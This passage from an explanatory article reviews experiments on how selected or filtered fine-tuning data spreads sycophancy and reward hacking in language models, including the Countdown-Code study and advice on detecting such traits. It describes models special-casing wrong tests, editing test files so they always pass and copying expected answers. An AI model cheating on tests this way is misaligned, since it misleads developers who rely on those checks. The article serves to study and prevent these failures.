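For sycophancy, they argue that selection does contribute, because unselected answers didn't increase it on average. The evidence for this is weaker. Sycophancy fell in only 6 of the 20 unselected runs, and the difference between 2 and 6 could easily be chance. The unselected answers also came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so selection wasn't the only difference between them and the candidates.

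The amplification condition doesn't answer the question either. Africa and Mani plotted how common each flaw was at each score, using scores from the consistency methods. Most of the curves, including those for sycophancy, were nearly flat, so selecting by those scores should have had little effect. The plots don't show whether the flaws were more common at higher scores from Skywork, the external reward model.

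The results also depend on the starting model. Across five of the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in the instruct version, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. With two 70B models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Each combination of model and method had only one run, but this is enough to show that a result from small models may not hold for large ones.

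### Honest answers that taught hacking

In a 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on programs that contained no hacks, and the model hacked more often afterwards. Each problem came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack.

To generate the training data, the researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. The model then hacked 28% of the time. They drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. An LLM judge did most of the checking, and a manual check found two or three hacks it had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.

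The researchers then deleted the added instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers. The model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, hacking fell.

The reasoning before each program probably explains this. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that a test was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get around the test, then wrote a correct program. Training on this example without the instruction teaches the model to think about getting around tests when nobody has suggested it.

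Critics replied that such suspicious reasoning makes the result less surprising, and that if it filled the whole dataset, the data would hardly be clean. The researchers looked at ten random examples and judged two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. Critics also proposed training on the programs without the reasoning to see whether the effect disappeared. The researchers agreed this would be valuable but hadn't done it, so the role of the reasoning remains unproven.

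The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own output. The data reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but by less than when the instruction stayed in the prompts. The experiment covered one kind of coding task, and the researchers don't think this mechanism explains reward hacking in leading models.

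Developers can make the same kind of change with instructions that don't mention hacking. If they sample responses with instructions about tone or format, as Meta did for Llama 3, and remove the instructions before fine-tuning, the policy learns to act as if it had received them. Developers often intend this, but the policy also learns any side effects of the instructions.

### A filter that let 1% through

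*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies the more ordinary case in which a filter misses a few hacks. The model must combine given numbers into a formula that reaches a target. It writes the formula in one file, and a second file tests it. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test always succeed. A separate calculation shows whether the formula solves the original problem.

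OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this data, then trained them with GRPO using a reward for passing the test.

Right after fine-tuning, the models almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat within 100 steps, and their cheating peaked at 80–90%. Without the fine-tuning, neither of them learned to cheat, and only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested did.

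Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after training on data with a small share of cheating examples. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time when 5% of its 2,000 training examples showed cheating, and about half the time when 10% or 20% did.

The habit spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, an LLM monitor flagged programs that copied expected answers from the visible tests or used a similar trick. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed those tests, it flagged 3% before any of this training and 38% after reinforcement learning.

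When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of the problems without cheating, more than with any other remedy they tried. Strict warnings in the prompt, for example, reduced cheating but stopped the model from solving anything.

The training solutions came from a stronger model, so this was not rejection sampling from the policy itself, but the filter worked the same way as a verifier.

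### Why filtering worked in one case and not the other

The difference seems to come from what the filter checked and whether the prompt changed. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini received the same ordinary prompt that the other models later trained on. Cheating meant changing a file, so checking the result was enough to detect it. GPT-4o-mini received an instruction that encouraged hacking, which affected its reasoning as well as its programs. The filter judged only the programs, and the researchers then removed the instruction that explained the reasoning.

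When the instruction stayed in place, training on filtered answers reduced hacking in GPT-4o-mini too, which fits the Countdown-Code result. An accurate check of the final answer therefore appears to be enough when the sampling and training prompts match and the reasoning contains little of the unwanted behaviour. This is an inference, since neither experiment varied only the reasoning.

### Checking for unwanted traits

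Before fine-tuning, a developer can plot how common a trait is at each score. The developer should first convert scores to ranks within each prompt, because scores for different prompts may have different offsets. With n = 30, the winner is among the top tenth of the policy's answers 96% of the time, so people or an LLM should label mostly answers from that tenth for the trait. A simpler test compares how often the trait appears among winners and among all candidates.

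A rising curve predicts that selection will spread the trait, but it doesn't show that the reward model is biased. Long answers, for example, may score higher because they contain more useful information. To test whether the trait itself changes the score, a developer can edit an answer to add or remove the trait and score both versions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases this way, starting from only 50 scored pairs. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model ranked the pair differently than people did, and if adding and removing the trait both confirm its effect on the score.

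Test prompts for sycophancy should include both correct and wrong suggestions from users. If all the suggestions were wrong, a reward model that always preferred responses disagreeing with the user would get a perfect score.

Even a flat curve doesn't show that the data is safe, since Africa and Mani's models changed a lot despite mostly flat curves. The developer should also compare the policy before and after fine-tuning, with a separate test for each trait of concern. Broad evaluations can miss a trait, as they did at OpenAI, and testing only for the expected trait can miss others. In Africa and Mani's runs, the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, even though the tracked flaw had decreased in many of the runs.

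The comparison needs repeating at the final model size and after any later reinforcement learning. In Countdown-Code, a test right after fine-tuning would have found almost no cheating, although the data had already prepared some models to learn it. A short trial of reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating is possible could reveal that effect before the full run.

People should also read the winning answers, along with their prompts and reasoning, because they can notice traits that no one thought to test for, such as the emojis and apologies in Llama 3's data. Showing each winner next to a random candidate for the same prompt helps, because the policy will probably learn any difference that recurs across many pairs.

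Reading a small random sample can miss rare problems such as cheating. When the developer knows what cheating would look like, a program can check every answer instead. Cheating in Countdown-Code always involved changing something the model should have left alone, so comparing the files before and after would have caught it.
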